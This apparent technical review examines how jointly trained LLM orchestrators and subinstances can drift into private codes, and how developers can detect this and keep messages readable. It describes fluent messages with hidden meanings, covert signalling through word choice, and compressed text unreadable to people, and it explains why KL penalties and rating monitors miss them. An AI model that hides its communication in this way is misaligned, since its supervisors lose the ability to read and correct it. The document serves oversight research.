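# Keeping messages between jointly trained language models readable: training methods beyond the KL penalty

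## How trained messages stop being readable, and what a KL penalty leaves open

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution over possible next tokens. Developers now let several copies of one model share a long task. One copy, the orchestrator, splits the task and writes a briefing for each part. Other copies, the subinstances, each work on one part and write a report back. These briefings and reports are the system's messages. They are in ordinary language as long as the model has only learned to imitate human text.

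Reinforcement learning changes the incentive by rewarding task success. The system attempts many tasks, a grader scores the results, and each update makes the text of successful attempts more probable. Training is joint when the updates reach both the writer and the reader of the messages and all derive from one score for the finished task. As a model trains on such a score, its text can gradually depart from ordinary language in form or meaning, which is called language drift. Drift matters to anyone supervising the system, because they would read the messages to see which copy asked for what. The usual precaution is a KL penalty, which lowers the reward more the further the trained model's token probabilities move from those of a fixed reference model.

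### A delegating system, step by step

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Coordination*, trained a system of this kind to answer hard research questions by searching the web. At each turn, the orchestrator either searches itself or sends out a batch of briefings, each with a bounded objective, the relevant evidence so far and the constraints still open. Each briefing starts a subinstance with its own context, which searches and then writes a report with findings, citations and remaining uncertainties. The orchestrator receives the report but not the pages the subinstance read. It may launch up to 16 subinstances before it writes the final answer, which an outside model compares with a reference to give a reward of 1 or 0.

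One of their examples asks for the number of extras (runs not credited to a batter) in a cricket match described only by clues. The orchestrator picked five candidate matches and gave one to each of five subinstances, with the same checklist: find the scorecard, count the ducks and run-outs, check who won the toss, and add up the extras. The reports ruled out four matches, and the fifth had 20 + 14 = 34 extras. The subtasks are well structured because a person can name each part, each briefing asks for one part, and the receiver does that part.

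To learn, the system makes four attempts at each question. It computes an "advantage" for each attempt by subtracting the average reward of the four from that attempt's reward, then dividing by the standard deviation of the four rewards. If two attempts succeed and two fail, the successes get +1 and the failures −1. The plainest version, which is Wu and colleagues' baseline, uses that one number to update the model on everything the orchestrator and the subinstances wrote in the attempt. All roles run on the same weights, so a single network learns both to write briefings and to act on them.

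Other recent systems are similar in the main respects. *Multi-Agent Deep Research* (2025) gives the orchestrator's earlier steps, including delegation, the same reward as its final output. *Mosaic* (2026) treats the subinstances' answers as intermediate evidence and does not grade them separately.

The reward depends only on the question and the final answer, so a briefing affects it only through what the receiver does next, whether or not a person can read the briefing. Suppose the orchestrator swapped the phrases "search the archive" and "run the tests" wherever they occur, and the subinstances swapped their responses to match. Every tool call and answer would stay the same, and so would the reward. The same holds for any private code that keeps different briefings distinct. English is favored at first because both sides already know it, but if their messages drift away from English, the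 task reward does not push them back.

Joint training may also push messages away from readable language. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) argues that joint optimisation rewards agents for transmitting only the distinctions their partners need, and that many rounds of it can stabilise both a code and the categories behind it. This mechanism is a proposal, which the essay supports with older experiments.

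Wu and colleagues' own method adds an outside judge that labels each report helpful, neutral or harmful. It does not label briefings. A helpful report is not penalized when the attempt fails, and a harmful one is not rewarded when the attempt succeeds. The judge assesses a report's evidence, not its wording. If it cannot establish what a report contributed, it labels the report neutral. Neutral reports keep the team's full training signal, so an unintelligible report in a successful attempt would presumably still become more probable.

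Their figures do give one sign that training can make messages less useful in a current system. Under the plain shared reward, the share of helpful reports fell from 27.1% at the starting checkpoint to 21.2%, and the harmful share rose from 12.9% to 13.8%. Accuracy on BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard web searches, fell from 72.5% to 71.0%. The run had only 34 recorded updates, and the team measured usefulness, accuracy and cost, but not readability.

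### Three kinds of language drift

The most recent direct evidence about wording comes from work on small networks from 2019 to 2021. Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, used a picture game. A speaker network receives two images and describes one, and a listener network receives the description and picks an image. The speaker began as an ordinary image captioner, and in the main experiments the listener learned alongside it.

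*Loss of grammar* (structural drift) is the easiest to notice. With no restraint on its language, the fine-tuned speaker produced "it is camping camping" and kept repeating "camping" to the end of the message. *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) gives a milder example from earlier work, in which "is it a cat?" became "is cat?". An ordinary language model detects this automatically because it assigns such strings very low probability.

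*Changed word meanings* (semantic drift) can leave the grammar intact. A speaker trained by Lazaridou and colleagues wrote "the tent is in the tree", using "tree" for the ground. In *Calibrate your listeners! Robust communication-based training for pragmatic speakers* (2021), speakers with a large vocabulary had to describe coloured shapes. They rarely used any word for a shape or a colour, yet they succeeded with the listener they had trained with, even in new games. Measuring success only with that listener would therefore have missed the problem.

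The most awkward case is a fluent message whose ordinary meaning no longer determines what the receiver does. Lazaridou and colleagues call this pragmatic drift. Lu and colleagues describe a related problem, functional drift, in which, for example, an agent agrees to a deal and then makes a different trade. In the picture game, the speaker once wrote "Mike has a hat", which was true of both images. A person could only have guessed which image was meant, but the trained listener chose correctly because the pair had attached some further meaning to the sentence.

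Lazaridou and colleagues tested how far this can go when every message is grammatical and true, by restricting the speaker to captions that people had written for the target image. When training adjusted only the choice of caption, human listeners succeeded in 92% of games and the trained listener in 88%. When training also adjusted the speaker's vision network, human listeners succeeded in 90% and the trained listener in 92%. When it adjusted the listener's vision network as well, the rates were 88% and 96%. As the shared reward changed more parts of the two models, their success depended more on something other than the words.

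This result is the most worrying one for a system that delegates subtasks. A briefing could read "check the 1987 scorecard" in fluent English when the subinstance has learned to do something else on receiving it. Fluency checks would not detect this, even though the system would no longer be dividing its work into the subtasks its briefings describe.

Some mismatches of this sort have causes other than drift. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) separates three requirements for messages between agents: the format can hold the needed information, the sender picks the relevant evidence, and the recipient uses it correctly. A weak recipient may misuse a clear message even when training did not cause the failure. Pragmatic drift shows up as a gap, caused by training, between what the trained partner gets from a message and what an outsider gets.

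### Two games in which drift can be measured

Later experiments mostly use one of two games. The first is the Lewis signalling game, named after the philosopher David Lewis, who discussed such games in *Convention* (1969). One player sees the state of the world and sends a signal, and the other acts on the signal without seeing the state. *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift* (2021) analyses the smallest version, which has two observations and two messages, "push red" and "push blue".

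Let *a* be the probability that the sender uses the ordinary phrase for what it sees, and *b* the probability that the receiver does what the phrase ordinarily means. The pair succeeds when both keep to ordinary usage or when both reverse it:

success = *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)

Success is perfect both at *a* = *b* = 1 and at *a* = *b* = 0, where "push red" means push blue. Which one joint training reaches depends on where it starts. The slope of success with respect to *a* is 2*b* − 1, and with respect to *b* it is 2*a* − 1. From *a* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.6, the sender improves slowly at first (slope 0.2), but the receiver gets worse twice as fast (slope −0.4). Once *b* falls below one half, *a* starts to fall too. The meanings flip whenever *a* + *b* starts below 1, even if the receiver understood English better than chance. A pretrained language model would normally start with both values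 near 1 and be safe here. The cases at risk would be rare or unfamiliar instructions, which the sender uses unreliably to begin with.

Lu and colleagues use a larger version. Each object has five properties with five possible values each, so there are 3,125 possible objects. The sender describes an object in five words from a vocabulary of 25, and a fixed dictionary assigns one word to each value. The task score is the share of properties that the receiver reconstructs correctly. The language score is the share of words that agree with the dictionary. If the task score ends up above the language score, the sender has conveyed some information using words that disagree with the dictionary.

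Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, devised the translation game to get the same kind of measurement in real language. Agent A translates French into English, and agent B translates A's English into German. Each is first trained separately on a corpus of translated talks. Joint training then uses image captions that exist in all three languages. Agent B learns to predict the correct German caption from A's English, and A's reward is the log-probability that B assigns to that caption. Neither agent sees the human English captions, which are used only for evaluation. Lee and colleagues measure task success by the quality of the German and drift by the quality of the English, scoring both with BLEU, which counts word sequences shared with a human translation. With no constraint on the English, the German score rose by 8 points while the English score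 fell by 15. They also had to cap the length of the English because agent A tended to repeat a token endlessly.

Lu and colleagues added two finer measures to the same game. They tracked grammar with the probability of the English under a separate language model. They tracked meaning by testing whether an image-retrieval model could find the captioned picture among 19 others from the English alone.

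In both games, the receiver reconstructs an object or translates a sentence, so it has no subtask that it could carry out or replace with another. The games can show whether words keep their form and meaning, but they provide much less evidence about whether a division of labour lasts.

### What a KL penalty charges for

With a KL penalty, training maximises

*J* = E[*R*] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here *R* is the task reward, π is the model in training, π_ref is the frozen reference (usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning), and β sets the strength of the penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over text the trained model writes, of the logarithm of the ratio between the trained model's probability for that text and the reference model's. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Current delegating and two-role systems use this penalty. Wu and colleagues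 penalize all roles against one reference with β = 0.001, and *JoMoHa* (2026), which trains two policies on one task reward, keeps a fixed reference for each.

Suppose that in some situation the reference model writes "search the archive" with probability 0.9 and "run the tests" with probability 0.1. Joint training produces an orchestrator that always writes "run the tests" there, and a subinstance that has learned to treat the phrase as a request for something else. The orchestrator's divergence from the reference model is ln(1/0.1), or about 2.3 nats. At β = 0.01, the KL penalty is 0.023, compared with a reward of 1 for solving the task. If the subinstance receives the same penalty for its new reading, the total is 0.046. Any change of meaning that raises the success rate by five percentage points therefore still increases the expected reward after the penalty.

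At β = 0.001, half a point would be enough. This is only a rough guide for a system like Wu and colleagues', because group-relative methods rescale the reward before the penalty applies, and implementations differ in whether they sum or average the divergence over tokens.

A β high enough to stop the private code also suppresses useful learning. Blocking a five-point gain takes a β just under 0.011, and blocking a twenty-point gain takes about 0.043. But the penalty is the same 2.3 nats if "run the tests" keeps its ordinary meaning and the orchestrator has learned that running the tests is the better move. This is because divergence from the reference measures how unusual a message is for the old model, not whether the receiver does what the message asks.

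Some private codes incur an even smaller KL penalty. If the reference model is equally likely to write "search the archive" and "look through the archive", a writer that uses the choice between them as a signal adds ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, to the KL divergence. At β = 0.01, that is a penalty of about 0.007. Every message stays fluent and literally true, as "Mike has a hat" was.

Lazaridou and colleagues' measurements fit this picture, though their networks were small. Without a KL term, the fine-tuned speaker's messages had an average log-probability of −442 under an ordinary language model. With the term, the average was −11.8, close to the original captioner's −8.6, so the penalty repaired most of the grammar. It helped human listeners less, raising the share of games in which they picked the right image from 62% to 69%, compared with 78% for the captioner before any reinforcement learning.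 The comparison with the captioner is approximate, because different groups of annotators judged the captioner and the fine-tuned speakers. The trained listener, however, did slightly better with the penalised speaker (79%) than the captioner's own listener had done (77%).

### Drift in the reasoning of single models

The fullest recent theory of drift concerns the reasoning a model writes before it answers, not messages between models. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) studies reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a model writes out its reasoning and then an answer, and gets a reward of 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The paper compares RLVR with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate example texts.

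Their definition of drift imagines a fixed distribution of what people would write, reasoning and answer together, in response to each prompt. A model's drift is the KL divergence from this human distribution to the model, averaged over prompts:

LD(π) = E over prompts *x* of KL( P_human(· | *x*) ‖ π(· | *x*) )

KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions being compared. A KL penalty averages over what the trained model writes. Sullivan and Koller's measure averages over what people write, and it becomes infinite if the model gives zero probability to anything a person might have written. If the invented reference model stands in for human language, the orchestrator that always writes "run the tests" is 2.3 nats away by the penalty's measure and infinitely far away by Sullivan and Koller's, even though the phrase is plain English.

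They prove three theorems, assuming finite text lengths and that the human distribution gives every possible text some probability.

1. RLVR permits unlimited drift. One can mix the starting model, in growing proportion, with a model that writes the reasoning people would be least likely to write and then gives the best answer. Reward never falls along the way, and drift grows without bound.
2. SFT does not. A run that never gets worse at imitating its dataset stays within some finite distance of human language, although the bound may be large.
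3. For any limit on drift there is a looser limit that allows a strictly higher expected reward.

The first theorem is about what drift is possible. Sullivan and Koller state that RLVR does not by itself cause drift, and that a particular SFT run may drift further than a particular RLVR run. The theorem's proof also needs some adjustment to apply to messages. In the proof, the model has the prompt when it answers, so its reasoning can be empty of content. A subinstance receives only its briefing, so an empty briefing would reduce reward. The exchange of phrases described earlier avoids this problem because a code can be unreadable and still carry everything the receiver needs.

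They hypothesize that a model's language drifts as a side effect of discovering new behaviour, and that it stays stable when the base model can already do the task and training only has to bring that behaviour out.

To test this, they trained three small base models on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. They trained each model with RLVR and with SFT, using five random seeds per combination, for 30 runs in total. To measure legibility, they cut off each piece of reasoning at ten points, from 0% to 90% of its length, and had three small instruction-tuned models predict the trained model's final answer from the partial reasoning, without seeing the question. A prediction counted as correct if it matched that final answer, even when the final answer was wrong. In a second test, the predictions came from sibling runs, which had the same base model and training method as the model that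 wrote the reasoning but different seeds.

| Base model | Accuracy before (last answer / first answer) | After RLVR | After SFT | Legibility to outside readers, RLVR minus SFT | Legibility to sibling runs, RLVR minus SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.02 / 0.06 | 0.23 | 0.32 | −0.24 (−0.28) | −0.17 (−0.15) |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.01 / 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.24 | −0.17 (−0.18) | −0.09 (−0.14) |
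| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.20 / 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.63 | +0.02 (+0.01) | +0.56 (+0.39) |

The legibility columns give the area under the curve of differences across the cutting points, with values for accuracy-matched checkpoints in brackets. There are two accuracies before training because base models go on to invent and answer further questions, and the grader takes the last answer. Qwen's first answer was often right, so it mainly had to learn to stop, while Llama and Gemma had to learn the task. Only Llama and Gemma became less legible under RLVR than under SFT, as the hypothesis predicts.

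The drift was mild. In one Llama run on a problem about a $100 grooming bill for a dog, the model wrote "The cost of the dog is $100" and still reached the right total. The sentence is grammatical, but it shows semantic drift because it turns the grooming bill into the price of the dog.

The comparison is between RLVR and SFT, and SFT trained directly on tidy worked solutions, so part of the gap may come from SFT making reasoning clearer. The contrast between novel and familiar tasks comes from comparing two models with one. Sullivan and Koller also conclude that each RLVR run drifts in its own direction, because sibling RLVR runs of Llama and Gemma read each other less well than their SFT counterparts did. The gap remained after matching for accuracy, which is evidence against the explanation that the RLVR readers were simply weaker. But the siblings' deficit was no larger than the outside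 readers', so the results are also consistent with the reasoning having become somewhat harder for every reader. If each run does drift in its own direction, training a model on the same data doesn't guarantee that it can interpret another run's text.

### Must a limit on drift limit reward?

Sullivan and Koller's third theorem is sound, but it supports much less than they conclude from it, which is that reasoning cannot stay monitorable without a loss of performance at the frontier. If that conclusion carried over to messages, every method of keeping them readable would reduce reward.

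In the proof, the reward-maximising model gives wrong answers zero probability and people give them some, so the model's drift is infinite whatever its reasoning looks like. For example, if people all write the same reasoning for a problem but get the final figure wrong 10% of the time, a model that copies the reasoning word for word and gets the figure wrong 1% of the time has a drift of 0.14 nats. The drift rises to 1.06 nats if the model is wrong once in a million times, and it is infinite if the model is never wrong. The text is equally readable in all three cases, so this definition counts a model as drifting merely because it is more reliable than people.

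Sullivan and Koller concede that changes in the answer alone can satisfy the theorem, but they count such changes as drift too. They argue that on a problem people usually get wrong, a model that kept to human reasoning and still answered correctly would be writing wrong arguments before right answers, and its words could no longer mean what they used to. This is a fair point about models that keep to typical human reasoning. But a model may also write a correct argument in plain words that few people would have found. Such a text has low probability under the human distribution, yet any competent reader can follow it, so the distance from typical human writing that the theorem constrains is different from readability.

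They list the lack of an empirical test of the theorem among their limitations. They also leave open how steeply reward falls as the limit tightens, which is what matters most to a practitioner. The available evidence is mixed and comes only from single models. They cite DeepSeek's 2025 report on its R1 models, in which discouraging a mixture of languages made the reasoning more readable but reduced performance somewhat. By contrast, *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) reports a run trained on task reward alone that reached 91.4% accuracy, with reasoning rated 3.98 out of 4 for legibility. That run shows that a model can achieve high reward and still write readable text, but it doesn't establish what happens on harder tasks. For jointly trained messages, the trade-off has to be measured by training at several strengths of restraint and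 recording task success and an outsider's understanding at each.

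## Testing whether messages are readable and name real subtasks

To measure that trade-off, a developer needs tests of what an outsider understands from a message. The developer should run them before choosing a training method, because even the starting model writes some unclear briefings, and then at every saved checkpoint, using the same held-out questions. The five tests below are ordered roughly from cheapest to most expensive. Three need only the logs of past runs: scoring messages with an outside language model, asking a reader model to restate them, and asking people to read a sample. The other two, swapping the receiver and editing messages, require rerunning part of the task.

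Most of the evidence here concerns the reasoning of single models. Where it does concern messages, the models had not trained together.

### Four conditions for subtask structure

A delegating system has kept its subtask structure if four things are true of its briefings:

1. A person who reads the briefing can name the subtask.
2. The receiver does that subtask.
3. If someone edits the briefing to ask for something else, the receiver's work changes to match.
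4. A new partner can do the subtask from the same briefing, and its report is about as useful to the orchestrator as the trained receiver's.

A system can meet some of these requirements and not others. A subinstance that always adds up the extras in a cricket match does what it is asked as long as every briefing asks for extras, but it would still add them up if someone edited the briefing to ask for something else. If a briefing leaves out the name of a database that the trained subinstance has learned to use, a person may be able to name the subtask, but a newcomer still can't finish it. A briefing in a dense notation that other models can decode may fail only the requirement that a person can tell what it asks for.

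A message can be readable but name the wrong subtask, as in this invented example. After joint training, an orchestrator answers 100 held-out questions about the number of extras in a match. For each question, it writes a briefing such as "Open the scorecard of the 1987 final and list the run-outs" (a run-out is one way for a batter to be out). The subinstance instead adds up the extras on the scorecard and reports the total, which the orchestrator gives as its answer. The pair gets 81% of the questions right.

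### Likelihood under an outside language model

The easiest test is to score every message with a language model from outside the training run. The usual measure is perplexity, which is *e* raised to the negative of the average log-probability per token. A perplexity of 10 means that the outside model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Specialised subjects also raise perplexity, so the score is more useful when compared with that of the starting checkpoint's messages on the same questions.

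Perplexity is good at detecting text that no longer resembles prose. In *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language*, Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2026) prompted Gemini 3.1 Pro to compress long passages for another language model, with no regard for human readers. The resulting text, which they call BabelTele, mixes languages, abbreviations, mathematical symbols and emoji. Across eight base models, its perplexity was 14 to 22 times that of the original passages. For Llama-3-8B, perplexity was 9.6 on the originals, 11.3 on ordinary summaries and 176.6 on BabelTele, so shortening alone does not explain the rise.

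Perplexity averages over a whole message, so it can hide a short strange stretch. If a 100-token briefing has a perplexity of 11 and three of its tokens become 10,000 times less likely, the perplexity rises only to about 14.5. Also recording the least likely stretch of each message would help catch such cases.

The invented briefings have a perplexity of 11, compared with 12 at the starting checkpoint, so they pass easily.

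### A reader model

A reader model can test meaning as well as form. It receives only the briefing and writes one sentence on what the receiver should do and return. Broken grammar, vague requests and references to things the receiver has never seen all make the restatement worse. In the invented case, the reader model restates 98 of the 100 briefings as requests for a list of run-outs. The private meaning of "run-outs" doesn't affect this score, because the test doesn't involve the receiver.

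In a second step, which takes little extra work, the reader model compares its restatement with the receiving subinstance's tool calls and report. Only 6 of the 100 logs match, because the other 94 contain a sum of extras and no run-outs. This comparison is less reliable when a subtask consists purely of reasoning, because there are no tool calls to check and the subinstance's report may have drifted along with the briefings.

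Asking a model for a rating is simpler than asking for a restatement. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) provide a prompt that any capable model can use to rate a reasoning trace from 0 to 4 on two scales. Legibility measures whether a person could follow the text, and coverage measures whether the text contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the model's answer. Complete reasoning in German after a question in English gets 0 for legibility and 4 for coverage.

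To check the ratings, the researchers deliberately damaged good traces. Encoding the text or replacing its words with nonsense cut legibility to between 0 and 50% of the maximum. Removing reasoning steps lowered coverage but often left legibility high. The researchers then rated correct answers from five models on hard benchmark questions. Legibility ranged from 97.3% of the maximum (Qwen3 235B) to 99.9% (Gemini 2.5 Flash), and coverage from 95.3% to 99.4%. All five models date from 2025, so the figures are most useful as a baseline for later models.

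The invented briefings would pass ratings like these. In one example from the rating prompt, the model correctly calculates the longest side of a triangle as 5, revises it to 2.92, and then answers 5. The trace gets full marks on both scales because they measure whether the necessary reasoning is present and readable. Emmons and colleagues deliberately leave consistency between text and answer to a separate evaluation, which matters most for messages. They also recommend against using the ratings as a training objective, because a measure tends to become unreliable once a model is trained to score well on it.

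Ratings can also change for reasons unrelated to training. In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025), Jose had an AI judge look for meaningless text in reasoning traces. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek-R1's traces had an average illegibility score of 4.30, and 29.4% of them scored above 7. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* reports a rerun of the same code in which only the company hosting the model changed. The average fell to 2.30, and no trace scored above 5. Both hosts apparently used 8-bit precision, so precision doesn't explain the gap. Some of the illegible text may therefore have come from the hosting rather than from R1's training. A developer who compares checkpoints should run them all on the same serving setup, because a change of software could otherwise look like drift.

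### What a weaker model can do with the text

A reader's success at a task is stronger evidence of readability than its opinion of the text. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, tested whether weak models could use strong models' reasoning. They collected 84,396 traces from 12 open models on competition mathematics, GPQA and logic puzzles from law-school admission tests. They cut each trace after every third sentence and had two small models, Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B, continue from each cut. Their main measure, first-order transfer utility, is the small models' average accuracy across the whole trace. Unlike the readers in Sullivan and Koller's partial-trace test, the small models also saw the question.

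| Model | Accuracy, all tasks | Transfer utility, rank of 12 | Weak models' average accuracy, logic puzzles | Trace length in tokens, logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 1 | 56.5% | 5,784 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 2 | 55.9% | 5,860 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3 | 52.6% | 5,293 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76% | 9 | 44.0% | 3,829 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11 | 44.1% | 2,544 |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 12 | 40.6% | 1,460 |

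In Roytburg and colleagues' results, the correlation between accuracy and transfer utility is only −0.39. They conclude that the most accurate models rank lowest for transfer utility. This is true of the two GPT-OSS models, but Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, the next most accurate, rank first and third. Transfer utility correlates more strongly with length (+0.68), although controlling for length barely changes the correlation with accuracy (−0.37). The finding about length is probably more useful for someone training a delegating system, because short traces tended to leave out steps that a weaker reader needed, and a reward that penalizes tokens would push briefings in the same direction.

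They also asked weak models to judge whether whole traces were correct. On mathematics with planted errors, the weak models raised fewer false alarms about traces from models with higher transfer utility (transfer utility had a correlation of 0.90 with the share of flagged traces that were wrong). On GPQA, no such link remained after correcting for length, presumably because the weak models lacked the scientific facts. These results are all correlational, and no people took part in the legibility test.

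Developers can adapt the method to messages by giving each briefing to a weak model and scoring how well it carries out the subtask. A low score could mean that the briefing is unclear or that the model is too weak. To tell which, developers can also test the same model on briefings that people have written for similar subtasks.

### People reading a sample

People may struggle to read a message that a model understands. Zhu and colleagues gave university students questions about either original passages or their BabelTele versions. The students were less accurate with BabelTele, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy stayed high. The test was small, with ten passages and three questions on each.

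They also had two agents work together on research tasks and compress their messages in this way. When both agents used Gemini 3.1 Pro, they used 38.96% fewer tokens and kept 96.6% of the score they achieved with uncompressed messages. When Gemini 3.1 Pro worked with GPT-5.4, the pair used 44.21% fewer tokens and kept 99.7% of the score. Models from two different companies could therefore cooperate almost as well through text that people struggle to read, though nobody had trained them to do this. Joint training that penalizes tokens could presumably draw on this existing ability. A reader model might then restate every message correctly while the people supervising the system understood very little.

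People and automated raters can also disagree about ordinary prose. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, showed four kinds of reasoning trace to separate groups of 25 people. On the statement "I understood the reasoning followed by the model", DeepSeek-R1's traces scored 3.46 out of 5, summaries of them 4.55, and traces generated by an algorithm 4.56. R1's readers also reported the greatest mental effort. Yet the automated rater used by Emmons and colleagues gave R1's traces 99.2% for legibility. The two results are compatible, because the questions were different and a text can be possible to follow without being easy. Still, a near-perfect automated score shouldn't replace human readers. Bhambri and colleagues also found that three of the four models they fine-tuned learned most from R1's traces, which is another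 reason not to infer readability from usefulness to a model.

Asking readers what subtask a briefing describes is a better test than asking how clear they found it. Each reader should write down the subtask before seeing the receiver's work, then check the log to see whether the receiver did it. In the invented case, readers take a random 20 of the 100 briefings and identify the run-outs as the subtask every time. In most cases, the log shows that the receiver summed the extras instead.

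A small sample can miss rare failures. If all 20 sampled briefings are clear, the share of unclear ones in a large run could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. With 60 clear briefings, the limit is about 5%. A developer could add a second sample of the briefings with the highest perplexity and the rarest instructions, where drift is most likely to start.

### The partner-swap test

The partner-swap test gives the same briefings to a different receiver and measures how far task success falls. The test can reveal a private code even when nobody knows what the code is. Lazaridou and colleagues ran a test of this kind on small networks when they compared human and trained listeners.

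In the invented case, the developer replaces the trained subinstance with the starting checkpoint, and success falls from 81% to 33%. It doesn't fall to zero because the orchestrator sometimes searches for the scorecard itself. Part of the drop may only reflect skill, since the trained subinstance has had more practice at reading scorecards. To estimate that part, the developer gives both receivers human-written briefings for another subtask, finding who won the toss. The trained subinstance succeeds 88% of the time and the starting checkpoint 82%. If the skill gap is similar for both subtasks, it explains about 6 of the 48 points, and the private meaning explains the other 42 or so.

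The developer should score the subtask separately from the finished task. Here the replacement lists the run-outs correctly for 95 of the 100 briefings, yet the orchestrator still fails because it needed a total. This indicates that the briefings are good English but the trained pair uses them to mean something else. If the replacement had failed at the subtask too, missing information or notation it couldn't read would be likelier explanations.

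The starting checkpoint is the easiest replacement to obtain, but a receiver from a separate training run is closer in skill to the original receiver and has had no chance to learn the same code. Only a human reader can show that people understand the messages. Zhu and colleagues had six models answer questions from passages that other models had compressed. The readers kept between 96% and 99.5% of their accuracy on the original passages when GPT-5.4 had compressed the text, but only 74% to 81% when one of the Kimi models had. Testing with a replacement model could therefore pass or fail a message that people find hard to read, depending on which model wrote it.

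If an orchestrator sends out five overlapping briefings, replacing one receiver may change very little, so it is safer to replace all the receivers. The test also needs enough questions to distinguish a real drop from noise. A 48-point drop is obvious with 100 questions per receiver, but when success is around 80%, detecting a 5-point drop at two standard errors takes about 500 questions per receiver.

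### Editing the message

A developer can test whether the words of a briefing control the receiver's work by editing one part of the briefing and running the trained receiver again. If they do, the matching part of the work should change and the rest should stay the same. Because models sample their text at random, the developer also needs to rerun some unedited briefings to see how much the work varies without an edit.

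The developer makes two separate edits to 50 of the invented briefings. Changing the year makes the subinstance open the other year's scorecard in 49 cases. Changing "run-outs" to "catches" makes it list catches in only 2 cases, and in the other 48 it still adds up the extras. So the subinstance reads the briefing and interprets the year literally, and only the words that name the subtask have a private meaning. None of the other tests could have located the private meaning so precisely.

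Edits to a message need to be plausible. If someone changes 1987 to 2087, a capable receiver may correct the apparent mistake, and the test would wrongly count the correction as a failure to follow the message. Rewording a message without changing its meaning also helps. If "list the run-outs" produces a sum of extras but "give the names of the run-out batters" produces names, the private meaning is attached to the exact phrase.

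The natural way to test a passage that nobody can read is to delete it. If the receiver does just as well without it, the passage was probably noise, but if the receiver does worse, the passage probably carried information, especially if deleting readable filler of the same length does no harm.

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) similarly recommends, for single models, that researchers who treat reasoning traces as evidence test whether the traces represent the process behind the answer, and report the result. It also cites training methods that make the important steps of a trace influence the answer more strongly, with gains on school mathematics problems. Training can therefore strengthen a text's influence on the work that follows, at least within one model.

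The main weakness of editing is that it tests only the features someone thinks to change. An orchestrator that sends a hidden signal by choosing between "search the archive" and "look through the archive" would pass every test that edits the year or the subtask. Finding that signal requires making many edits to wording that looks unimportant and rerunning the receiver after each one, which is why this test takes the most work.

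## Mixing pretraining text into reinforcement learning

The most direct way to keep a model writing ordinary language is to keep training it on ordinary language. A language model first learns to write through pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token in a large collection of documents. Developers can continue a little of this training during reinforcement learning, so that every update trains the model on both the task reward and the prediction of normal text. This text is one kind of anchor data, which is human-written or human-approved text that the model keeps training on during reinforcement learning. All the evidence on this method comes from single models, and much of it comes from fine-tuning on example texts instead of reinforcement learning.

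### The combined objective

In a delegating system, each update would have three steps:

1. The system attempts a batch of tasks, and the developer computes the usual reinforcement-learning gradient (the direction in which to change the weights) on everything the orchestrator and the subinstances wrote.
2. The developer runs the same model over a batch of documents and computes the gradient of the next-token loss, which is high when the model gives the actual next token a low probability.
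3. The developer multiplies the second gradient by a weight γ, adds it to the first and updates the model.

With a KL penalty included, training then maximises

*J* = E[*R*] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + γ · E over documents *x* of log π(*x*)

Unlike the KL penalty, the pretraining term averages over documents that do not depend on the model's output, and it involves neither a reward nor a receiver. If the orchestrator and the subinstances share one set of weights, one term covers them all. Otherwise, each network needs its own.

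The method dates from InstructGPT, an early instruction-following version of GPT-3. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained GPT-3 against a model of human preferences and found that it got worse at several standard benchmarks, including reading comprehension and translation. They recovered most of the lost performance by adding the next-token loss on random samples of GPT-3's training data. They called this variant PPO-ptx, after the reinforcement-learning algorithm PPO and the pretraining mix. They weighted the pretraining loss by γ = 27.8 and the KL penalty by β = 0.02, and used eight pretraining examples for every reinforcement-learning episode, or about 2 million examples in total.

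They also tried raising β, the weight on the KL penalty. On their smallest model, which had 1.3 billion parameters, setting γ, the weight on the pretraining text, to 20 or more restored the scores on two reading benchmarks while reducing the reward only slightly. A higher β reduced the reward considerably and never fully restored the scores. This is good evidence that the text term can preserve something that a KL penalty doesn't. However, the evidence is about benchmark performance in a model that answered one prompt at a time, not about messages between models.

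Training the largest PPO-ptx model took 60 petaflop/s-days of computation, less than 2% of what GPT-3's pretraining had taken. Documents also take less computation per token than task attempts, because they need no sampling, tool calls or grading.

### Recent training runs

The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes using such a loss to train a model with about a trillion parameters. The developers, at the Chinese company Moonshot AI, added a "PTX loss" to reinforcement learning, computed on "hand-selected, high-quality samples" instead of random web text. They wanted to stop the model from forgetting valuable data and from overfitting to the limited set of tasks in the training run. They credit the loss with substantially improving generalization across domains, but the report doesn't give its weight, its share of the batch or a comparison with a run without it.

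In the Kimi K2 report, "joint RL training" means training one model on many kinds of task together, not training the writer and reader of a message together. The regularization term in its objective compares the model with the previous version of itself, not with a fixed reference, so it limits the change at each step but doesn't stop many small changes from adding up. The PTX loss is therefore the part of the objective that ties the model to something fixed.

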